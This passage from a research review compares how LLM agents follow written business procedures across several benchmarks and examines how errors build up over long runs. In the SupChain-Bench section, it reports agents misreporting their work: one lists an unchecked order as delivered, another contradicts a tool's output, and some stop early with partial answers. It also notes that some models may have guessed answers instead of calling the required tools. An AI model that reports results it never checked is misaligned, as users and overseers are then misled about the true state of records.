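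The newest models in the 2026 version, the Claude 4.5 models from late 2025, did no better than the ones before them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about the same as Claude 4 Sonnet with function calling and five points lower with ReAct. Nandi and colleagues take this as a warning to test a new model on the actual procedure before switching to it. Current models are much stronger in general, and the newest Claude models always reason before they act, so the choice between these two prompts may matter less for them.

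Three open models, which ran only with ReAct, did surprisingly well on a few procedures. On video annotation, gpt-oss-120b had the best score of all, 58%, although its average over all the procedures was the lowest. Nandi and colleagues report that it took 3.2 seconds on average for this task, while Claude 4 Opus with ReAct took 74 seconds and scored 38%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58% in 5.7 seconds. Faster hardware or shorter answers explain some of the difference in time. But the procedure has eight steps and requires six tools, and three seconds leaves little time to call them one after another. These models may have made a call or two and guessed the rest. The benchmark checks only final answers, so this can't be ruled out.

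### A comparison that includes acting only

The similarly named *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does check the steps. It uses simulated customer-service systems and provides each procedure twice, in prose for the agent and as a program that determines which actions are allowed and which checks have to come first.

For example, to schedule a driving test, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The test cases cover different combinations of met and unmet conditions, so the agent should sometimes refuse. To pass, an agent has to make all the required checks in a permitted order, take no forbidden action and leave the database in the right state. If it schedules the driving test without checking the user's age, it fails even if the user is old enough.

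The comparison of schemes comes from the first version of the paper, *AgentOrca*, which has 663 tasks for a bank, a library, a healthcare provider, an online market and a motor-vehicle office. The comparison includes a true acting-only agent. Function calling did best, followed by ReAct and then acting only. Function calling's lead over the other two was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ReAct and acting only both depend on special prompts, while function calling uses a format that the model learned in training. ReAct's advantage over acting only is therefore the better evidence that written reasoning helps an agent follow a procedure. Like gpt-oss-120b's results on tau-bench, function calling's advantage over ReAct shows how much a familiar format can help, but it doesn't show that an agent does better without reasoning.

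Reasoning models generally did best. Li and colleagues tested them only on the 130 healthcare tasks, which were the hardest. With function calling, OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% of these tasks, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 23.1% with function calling, while its reasoning version passed 83.1% with ReAct. Li and colleagues credit the thorough planning that reasoning models do before they act. DeepSeek-R1 passed only 54.7%, possibly because it often reasoned at length and then failed to write its action in the required format.

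All of these models are now old. The benchmark's June 2025 revision has more than 900 test cases in seven domains and covers 18 models. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high still did best, and many other strong models passed only 30% to 50% of the cases.

### ReAct without a written procedure

ReAct has a much larger advantage on *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026), which tests models on questions about orders in a simulated supply-chain database. A customer's order can lead to several fulfilment orders, each of which can split into several warehouse orders. The written procedure tells the agent to find all of these, check the status of each fulfilment order, look up the reason for any cancellation or error, and then check every warehouse order. An agent is right if it retrieves the same information as a program that ran the procedure in advance.

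Guan and colleagues first tested function calling with and without the written procedure. They then ran ReAct without it. To rule out the possibility that ReAct did better only because it used more computation, they also gave function calling five attempts per question with the procedure and compared this with a single ReAct run. The scores for some of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Function calling, no procedure | Function calling, with procedure | Function calling, with procedure, five attempts | ReAct, no procedure, one run |
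|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 26.5 | 34.7 | 42.9 | 70.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.6 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.1 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.5 | 84.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.7 | 84.7 | – | – |

For the two Claude models and Gemini, one ReAct run without the procedure scored about 30 points higher than five attempts with it. Guan and colleagues conclude that ReAct lets models work out their own procedure, which is more effective than following one that experts wrote.

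The last two columns can't show that, because they differ both in the scheme and in whether the agent had the procedure. The first and last columns make a cleaner comparison, since neither agent had the procedure. ReAct added 44 points for Claude 4 Opus, 40 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in that comparison, but only 6 for GPT-4.1. Guan and colleagues don't report results for a ReAct agent that also has the written procedure, which is the combination most companies would want.

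The size of these gains is also a little hard to explain. The single ReAct run had a limit of ten thought-action steps, while the function-calling runs often needed more than 20 tool calls. To reach 70%, ReAct presumably had to make several calls in one step. If so, the two setups also differed in how easily an agent could check a long list of orders.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano scored highest in the table, using ordinary function calling and the written procedure. Even the small GPT-5-nano rose from 25.5% to 84.7%. These are reasoning models, so they may already do internally much of what ReAct prompts other models to do. GPT-5 was not tested with ReAct, so we don't know whether ReAct would have improved its score.

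Guan and colleagues voted over five ReAct runs in their full system, but voting added little for these models, raising Claude 4 Opus from 70.4% to 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.5% to 72.4%. The test appears from the percentages to have about 100 questions, so gains this small could be due to chance.

### Long texts, many steps and unnecessary tools

Unnecessary tools make a procedure harder. In SOP-Bench's video-annotation procedure, the agent needs 6 tools but has 26, many of which do similar things. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate with ReAct rose from 20.8% to 37%.

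That is a large gain from a simple change, but the agent still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks. The video-moderation procedure has 25 tools, also with many distractors, and the same agent with the same model succeeded 95% of the time. A long list of tools therefore doesn't always hurt performance much. The effect may depend on how easily the agent can tell from the procedure which tool to use.

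Li and colleagues ran a similar test in their customer-service systems. They gave the agent only the tools for the user's request and its required checks, instead of every tool in the domain. All the models except GPT-4o did significantly better with the shorter list. But shortening the list also removed the rules for all the other actions, so the test doesn't show whether the extra tools or the extra text had hurt performance.

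Nandi and colleagues suggest that long texts may be harder for agents than complicated logic. They compare two procedures:

| | Video annotation | Referral fraud, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text (tokens) | 4,492 | 2,576 |
| Steps | 8 | 28 |
| Decision points | 2 | 12 |
| Tools | 26 | 6 |
| Average success | 28% | 84% |

The procedure with more than three times as many steps has three times the success rate, which is a good reason not to judge a procedure's difficulty by its number of steps. The comparison is weak evidence that the length of the text explains the difference, because the two procedures also differ in subject, tools and required output. Nandi and colleagues make the same point, and their experiment shows that the extra tools cause some of the difficulty with video annotation.

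Other procedures in the set don't fit the explanation well. The one for flagged content has only 850 tokens and 4 tools, but the eight Claude models average below 40% on it with either agent. This may be because the procedure leaves some thresholds and decision criteria for the agent to interpret. Human experts also had trouble predicting which procedures would be hard for agents. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the harder fraud procedure at 8.67 and the warehouse procedure at 4.67, but the agents do far better on the fraud procedure.

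The two versions of the fraud procedure give a better comparison because they have the same purpose. The easier version has three possible outcomes and the harder one has seven, which also depend on earlier violations, the timing of registrations and the amount of money involved. Claude 4 Opus did about equally well on both, but took 51.5% longer on the harder version with function calling and 34.2% longer with ReAct. Weaker models did much worse on the harder version. With ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 52.5% to 8.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 52.5% to 6%. The harder procedure is also about 70% longer and has twice as many tools, so even here it isn't certain that the added logic caused the fall.

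In *SupChain-Bench*, the procedure stays the same and only the number of steps changes, because some orders split into more parts than others. With the written procedure, GPT-5 correctly answered 86.4% of questions with fewer than 15 steps and 88.6% of those with more than 25. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 50.0% to 11.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 45.5% to 28.6%. On the longest questions, neither of these two models did better with the procedure than without it. Guan and colleagues found that many models other than GPT-5 stopped at a partial answer before finishing the procedure.

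### How the agents go wrong

In Li and colleagues' runs, agents most often failed by breaking the required sequence of checks, and next most often by misjudging whether the conditions allowed the action. They made few incorrect tool calls, which are no longer the main problem.

Models have similar trouble without tools. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 397 cases from 23 real business scenarios. The model receives the whole procedure and a user's input in one prompt, and has to return its decision in a fixed format. In 13 scenarios it has to pick from many options, and in the other 10 it has to follow a deep series of branches. Nearly all the leading models tested struggled. Wang and colleagues sort the errors into failing to follow the procedure's route, mishandling the way people really talk, and getting times or sums wrong. Since the model calls no tools, tool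 feedback can't have caused these errors, and a better way to call tools wouldn't remove them.

With tools, an agent can also leave out part of the work or misreport what it found. In *SupChain-Bench*, a missing warehouse status accounted for 4,215 of roughly 6,600 errors. The warehouse orders come last in the procedure, so an agent that stops early never reaches them. Guan and colleagues also trace many of these errors to fields with unexpected names and to agents that didn't go through every order on the list. Another 974 errors involved how the agent used its tools, such as giving an answer that contradicted what a tool had returned.

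One question concerned a cancelled order with three warehouse orders. The agent found all three but checked only the first two. The first was in transit and the second had been delivered. Its answer listed the third as delivered too. In another run on the same question, the agent made the same eight calls and again didn't check the third warehouse order. It also reported the first as cancelled, although the tool had returned "in transit".

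## What happens when the procedure is a manual of thousands of rules?

GPT-5 answered about 85% of Guan and colleagues' supply-chain questions correctly when given a written procedure short enough to fit in its prompt. Some professional work follows a manual of thousands of pages, and an agent has to find the right rules before it can apply them. GPT-5 did far worse on two such jobs in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (TAM; Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026).

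One job is diagnosis coding, in which the agent reads a hospital's summary of a patient's stay and lists the official codes for the diagnoses, which American hospitals need for billing. It has a 1,304-page index for finding possible codes, a 1,942-page list for checking them, and 120 pages of guidelines on which codes to include and which to put first. If opioids caused a patient's constipation, for example, the agent has to code both the constipation and the reaction to the drug. The 1,000 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, and have an average of 12.85 codes each.

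The other job is to calculate the offense level in a US federal criminal case. This is a number from 1 to 43 that, together with the defendant's criminal history, gives the recommended range of prison time. The agent has the federal criminal code, the sentencing guidelines (608 pages in 2021) and a summary of the facts. The 200 cases average 65 facts each.

### One sentencing calculation

In one published case, the defendant faces three counts: conspiracy to commit bank fraud, aggravated identity theft, and a marijuana conspiracy. The calculation goes like this:

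1. Look up which guideline applies to each count.
2. Start the fraud count at 7. Add 16 for the amount lost, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated methods and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 30.
3. Start the marijuana count at 24. Add 2 for keeping premises for drugs and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 29.
4. Leave out the identity theft, which carries a separate sentence.
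5. Combine the two counts. Because they are so close in level, add 2 to the higher one, which makes 32.
6. Subtract 3 because the defendant accepted responsibility. The offense level is 29.

A mistake in step 2 can change what happens in step 5, even if the agent does every later step correctly with the numbers it has. Suppose the agent starts the fraud count at 20 instead of 7. (Soni and colleagues give 20 in a short summary of this case, which conflicts with their full calculation.) The fraud count then comes to 43, which is 14 levels above the marijuana count. The guidelines disregard a count that is nine or more levels below the highest, so the marijuana count no longer adds anything, and the final level is 40.

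Other mistakes don't show up in the answer. If the agent forgets the defendant's role in the marijuana count, that count falls to level 26. This is still close enough to the fraud count to add 2 levels, so the final answer remains 29. TAM would count this ungrounded answer as correct.

### Four ways of using the manuals

Soni and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same cases and manuals in four arrangements. In the simplest, software retrieved a few relevant passages once and GPT-5 answered from them. In the second, GPT-5 could read the passages and search again. The third, a ReAct agent, instead had browsing tools that opened one index entry, code or section at a time, with eight tools for coding and seven for sentencing. The fourth used the same browsing tools but split the job among a chain of specialised workers, each of which received only what it needed for its step and passed a short report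 to the next.

For coding, precision is the share of the agent's codes that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference codes that the agent found. An exact match requires the same codes in any order. Primary-diagnosis accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent's first code is correct.

| Arrangement | Coding: exact match | Coding: precision | Coding: recall | Coding: primary diagnosis | Sentencing: exact match | Sentencing: average error (levels) |
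|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 1% | 52% | 33% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Repeated retrieval | 1% | 59% | 37% | 45.7% | 11% | 2.80 |
| ReAct with browsing tools | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Chain of workers | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

On sentencing, ReAct got 31 cases exactly right and single retrieval got 15, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gaps between ReAct, repeated retrieval and the workers could be due to chance. Although ReAct was exactly right more often, it had the largest average error because its wrong answers were further off. An error of three levels can add tens of months to the recommended sentence.

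An agent that retrieves, reasons and retrieves again is interleaving, just as ReAct is. The first two rows of the table are therefore a better test of interleaving than ReAct's results, and in those rows the interleaved agent did slightly better on both jobs. ReAct differs from repeated retrieval mainly in its tools, which seem to have helped with sentencing and hurt with coding.

### Why did browsing help with only one of the jobs?

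Soni and colleagues don't test this, but their precision and recall figures offer a clue, because together they imply how many codes each agent listed. Both retrieval agents listed about 8 codes per case, while ReAct and the workers, which shared the browsing tools, listed about 5.9. The average reference answer has 12.85 codes, so an agent that lists 5.9 would miss more than half of them even if all of its own were right.

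A search can return passages about several conditions at once, but a browsing agent has to open an index entry and then a code entry for each condition. The ReAct prompt required both steps before the agent settled on a code, so thirteen codes would take at least 26 lookups. The agent also gets little warning if it stops too soon, because most of the diagnoses are in the patient's summary and not in the tool results.

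In sentencing, the statute leads to a guideline, the guideline lists the possible adjustments, and the calculation ends in a single number. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files suggested that reasoning helps most right after a result that could change the next step, and sentencing lookups produce many such results.

ReAct's low score for the primary diagnosis probably has a different cause. The workers used the same tools and found almost the same share of the codes as ReAct, but they put the right code first in 50.1% of cases, compared with 20% for ReAct. The ReAct agent may often have found the main diagnosis but listed it further down. Its instructions were to produce a set of codes, and they mentioned order only as one reason to consult the guidelines, while the last worker in the chain audited the whole answer. Counting how often the correct primary diagnosis appeared anywhere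 in ReAct's list would test this explanation.

### The wrong branch

Soni and colleagues also read 50 of the ReAct runs that failed, 25 from each job, and labelled each by the first visible mistake.

| First visible mistake | Coding | Sentencing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global inconsistency | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| Stopped early | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Missed a required element | 0 | 5 | 5 |

"Global inconsistency" is a broad label. In coding, it usually means that the agent chose the wrong index term or family of codes early on and then worked sensibly from that choice. In sentencing, it means that the agent either started from the wrong guideline or combined the counts without checking the whole calculation. The elements the agent missed include reductions that the guidelines require.

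The labels probably understate how often the coding agent stopped too soon. A run that took a wrong branch and then left out seven codes is labelled only as a wrong branch, and the average ReAct run left out far more codes than we would expect if only three runs in 25 had stopped early. Soni and colleagues labelled only ReAct runs, so we don't know whether the other arrangements went wrong in the same places.

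Early mistakes are easier to see in customs codes because each code runs from general to specific. The first two digits give a broad chapter, such as plastics, and the last four vary by country. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, asked GPT-5 for the ten-digit codes of 632 products, both without tools and as an agent that could search the web. The table gives the percentage of products whose code was right up to each digit.

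| | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 82.1 | 70.9 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 82.1 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 46.8 |

The agent did much better overall than the model without tools, but nearly all of its advantage came from the last four digits. It chose the wrong chapter just as often. Human experts get 95% of the full codes right. Yang and colleagues also gave three agents principles that experts use to apply the tariff rules. One agent's score rose by 1.7 points, another's fell by 3.0 and the third's didn't change.

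*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model takes the wrong branch. A plastic filament made of polylactic acid belongs under plastic filaments, because the notes to that chapter put form before material. A model that classifies it by material puts it under polylactic acid and gives a plausible explanation for the wrong code.

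Their own system follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose the next one. It narrows about 40 possible headings to ten, then loads the chapter notes that could rule some of those out before choosing a heading. With Qwen3.6-plus, it classified 64.2% of the same products correctly to six digits, close to the GPT-5 agent's 62.4%. Because the models differ, this doesn't show which design is better, but fixing the order apparently did little harm to accuracy here.

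### How good are the reference answers?

An exact match is a strict test for coding. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 13 codes right would match the whole set only 25% of the time. The reference sets also contain some doubtful choices. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Eng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with suspected appendicitis from the same hospital records. The agent found both reference codes and added one for the patient's sleep apnoea, which was a defensible reading of the rules but would have failed an exact match.

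People also disagree about codes. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, a French study from 2008, two senior doctors recoded 100 records. Both matched the original main diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. On average, each doctor matched it about half the time, about as often as TAM's chain of workers got the primary diagnosis right. These were intensive-care doctors, and trained coders may well agree more often. Soni and colleagues argue that disagreement alone can't explain recall of 37% or less, which seems right. But the 1% rate of exact matches is a poor measure of how close the agents came.

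The sentencing answers have a different weakness, because each comes from a memorandum in which one side proposes an offense level to the judge. Where there was a choice of memoranda, the answer usually came from the government's. Human reviewers checked that the documents supported each figure, but the other side or the judge may have arrived at a different one.

The worker chain's sentencing results are also incomplete, because in 35 of the 200 cases a statute's text triggered the model provider's content filter and the run ended without an answer. If those runs were counted as failures in the 14.5% accuracy figure, the workers got 17.6% of the remaining cases right, slightly above ReAct. Their low average error was presumably calculated without these cases, so it may not be comparable with the others.

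Scoring only the answer can also be too generous, as the forgotten marijuana adjustment shows. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the written reasoning of six models on decisions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers lacked some of the required grounds. In one example, a model rejects a claim because of a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver. The rejection is correct, but only because the claim wasn't covered anyway. The standard is strict, since reasoning that justifies the answer can still count as incomplete.

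### Do newer models do better?

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and there seem to be no published TAM scores for newer models. Eng and colleagues come closest. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on records from the same hospital, with a sample that included more rare codes than usual. They compared an agent that browsed the coding manuals freely with CodeSeeker, a system that always analyses the note, locates codes, assigns them and verifies them, in that order. These are the scores with Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

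| | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses, fixed order | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| All diagnoses, free browsing | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Injuries and their causes, fixed order | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Injuries and their causes, free browsing | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

The fixed order did better on ordinary diagnoses, especially rare ones, but this depends on the model. With GPT-5.2, it had almost no advantage on rare codes and did worse on common ones.

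The result was reversed for injuries. A broken hip may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. Letting the agent decide what to look up next may help here, but the free agent also had a tool for searching the index of external causes, and CodeSeeker apparently couldn't retrieve those codes at all. Even so, between 66% and 86% of the injury-related codes the free agent missed, depending on the type, had never appeared in any of its search results.

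The manuals helped Claude Opus 4.6 only a little on the ordinary sample, where it found about 46% of the reference codes with the tools and 41% from memory. TAM includes no test without the manuals, so we can't tell how much they helped GPT-5.

Newer models are not reliably better at coding from memory. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests models on 2,755 patient records without supplying a manual. Two certified coders agreed on the reference codes. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.6%. GPT-5 scored 49.6%, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.5% and 49.8%. Most errors were omitted diagnoses, as in TAM.

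Applying the rules is hard even after a model has found them. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) puts all the rules the model needs in the prompt, about 6,000 tokens for the tax questions. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on 35 hard tax calculations, 44.4%, when it translated the rules and facts into a program that a computer then ran. Adding worked examples of such programs to the prompt raised o3's score to 90.8% on airline baggage fees but lowered it to 15.2% on tax. The tax scores are uncertain by about 15 points either way because there are so few cases, and stronger models now exist.

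In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which supplied all the taxpayer's facts, the best model calculated fewer than a third of 51 returns correctly. Current models do much better on *TaxLab*, a more recent test from Columbia University's DAPLab that covers 3,142 rules of US income tax. The agent receives an empty return, official guidance and some of the taxpayer's facts, and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the missing ones. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of filings. The official guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's score on this measure by 7.3 points.

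Better models probably account for much of that improvement, though the two tests differ in their cases and scoring. TaxLab also has cleaner reference answers than TAM, because a program calculated them and an accountant reviewed every one. A tax return has a labelled space for each item, so the agent can see what it has not yet filled in, whereas a hospital coder starts with a blank list.

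## Why do errors grow with the length of a run?

A hospital stay can need thirteen codes and a tax return can have dozens of fields, and one mistake spoils the whole result. Longer runs give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so they would fail more often even if the agent were equally reliable at every step. In several experiments, the chance of an error at each step also rose as the run went on.

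### Small risks over many steps

Suppose that an agent has the same chance $p$ of getting every step right, that earlier steps make no difference to it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and its chance of getting $t$ steps right is $p^t$. The horizon length $H$ is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate $s$. Solving $p^H = s$ gives

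$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this makes single-step tests misleading. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

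A company would care more about the right-hand columns. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but if 99% of cases must be correct, the procedure can have only 10 steps.

### What if the agent can recover?

The formula treats every error as final. Suppose instead that an agent on course goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and that an agent off course gets back on with probability $r$. Over a long run, it must leave the right course about as often as it returns. If $x$ is the share of time it spends on course, then $xe = (1-x)r$, and so

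$$x = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $r = 0.2$, the agent's chance of being on course falls to about 91% within ten steps and stays there, however long the run. Without recovery, the same error rate leaves only 36% of runs free of errors after 50 steps.

To recover, an agent has to notice the mistake, find the right information and undo what it did. In the supplier check, an agent that misreads a score can look it up again before it approves the supplier, but a second lookup is little use once the approval has gone out. An agent can usually recover from mistakes in lookups, drafts and searches of a house, but often can't undo payments, emails to customers or deleted records. Many procedures contain both kinds of step. If one error in ten is permanent in the example above, the agent's chance of being on course again falls as the run gets longer, from 84% after 50 steps to 37% after 500.

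Agents recover from some errors on their own, including 56.8% of the later errors in the pairs that *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined, but $r$ may not stay constant. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos over several turns. They dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Harder questions probably explain part of this fall, since models stay wrong longest on them.

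### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant over a run. In their running-sum task, the model received one word per turn, had to look up its value and add it to a total, and had to reply with the new total without any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even for Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Step accuracy also declined over the run.

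The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they received numbers directly and added them to a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and it fell faster on the full task. They seem to have difficulty keeping a total up to date while doing something else. Sinha and colleagues think execution errors like these also explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, because the models in that dispute followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

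Accuracy declines similarly on other repetitive tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), it began to fall faster than $p^t$ at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 items, which were far too short to fill the models' context windows of around 100,000 tokens or more. The noise formula that Raju and Netrapalli fitted to the Tower of Hanoi also drops more sharply than $p^t$.

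### Do errors lead to more errors?

A model might become less accurate because its context is longer, whatever the context contains (long-context decline), or because its own earlier mistakes make new ones more likely (self-conditioning). To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They kept the length the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

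The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when every earlier answer was correct. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered their accuracy at turn 100 further, and the drop grew with the number of wrong answers.

Larger models handled long runs much better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so size did not remove self-conditioning.

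Errors may grow because a language model writes what is likely to come next, and after a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is quite likely. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. The effect also occurs in tasks other than sums. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), earlier mistakes in the context led models, including proprietary ones, into errors on questions they had initially answered confidently.

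Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models tested by Sinha and colleagues. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deleted old thoughts before each turn, and the new thoughts didn't refer back to earlier answers.

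That may not carry over to procedures where the agent must rely on its earlier results. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files, Qwen3-8B sometimes acted on its own outdated note even when it reasoned afresh.

Sinha and colleagues tried some other remedies:

- Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not stop self-conditioning in the Gemma3 models.
- Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.
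- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last one and the new word. An agent whose ninth step depends on the result of its second would lose information it needs.

### Errors that persist without spreading

A single error can also ruin the rest of a run even if the model is no less accurate at each later step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on a ledger of 400 records, sent one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before.

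In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never lost count. Serval then changed one of the model's answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later step was correct by the usual definition of step accuracy, since the model added 1 every time, but every count it wrote was wrong. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

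The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. It still spotted repeats from 5 or 40 steps back as well as before, but it missed a quarter of those from 150 steps back and began to flag new codes as repeats. An agent that checks a long batch of invoices for duplicates could make the same mistakes.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before every record, the model lost even the count in all 20 runs. This result comes from one small model, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding material to an agent's context is harmless.

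### How many steps can a model do in one turn?

For another test, Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. These were the limits for some reasoning models in 2025, with the step accuracy that each would need if it were constant:

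| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini could, although their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These length limits are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 samples per leading model. A model can also split a list of numbers into parts and add them in any order, which an agent can't do when each tool call depends on the result of the last.

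There seem to be no published results from this test for newer models. *LongCoT*, a more recent collection of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry and chess, also requires very long reasoning in one turn. Leading models can do each step on its own, yet GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1% when the collection was released. These problems require planning as well as execution, so the low scores don't show that newer models have become worse at carrying out a given list of steps.

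### How much of this happens in realistic tasks?

Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resemble self-conditioning. They counted a failure as similar if the annotation described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

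They acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs are correct is subjective. The annotations also can't show that earlier errors caused the later ones, since an agent may repeat a bad search simply because it can't come up with a better one.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for ALFWorld. GPT-5.1 solved 80.5% of the games in which it made no invalid moves and 33.3% of those in which it made at least one. Difficulty could explain that gap, since harder games lead to more errors and are won less often anyway. So the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B partway through its games and added one to three turns of either failed actions or neutral text of the same length to its history. Neither changed the state of the game or the number of moves left. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

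| Turns added | Failed actions, a quarter of the way in | Neutral text, a quarter of the way in | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral text, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions always did more harm than neutral text, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three added turns, however, about two-thirds of the loss came from the extra length alone. Self-conditioning appears to have a real but modest effect in this game, at least over a few turns.

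Deleting one real failure from the history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These figures come from different sets of games, because Wang and colleagues could delete two failures only in games that already had at least two. Deleting failures also shortens the context.

A clean history is not always better for an agent. An invalid move in ALFWorld leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent can do without a record of it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested cases where the mistake remains in the environment. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over at each of 319 points where an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong value.

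With the original history, the new agents got 50% of the remaining values right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the right value being entered, while the system still held the wrong one, accuracy fell to 44%. A truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. The rewritten history and the truthful note both contained the right value, so its availability can't explain the difference, but an agent has little reason to return to a step that its history shows as finished.

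When an agent follows a written procedure, removing a failed call that had no effect from the history seems safe and may even help. But an error that changed a record should stay there, with a clear note about what is wrong, until the agent has fixed it.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks of very different lengths, most of them in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent is expected to complete with a given probability.

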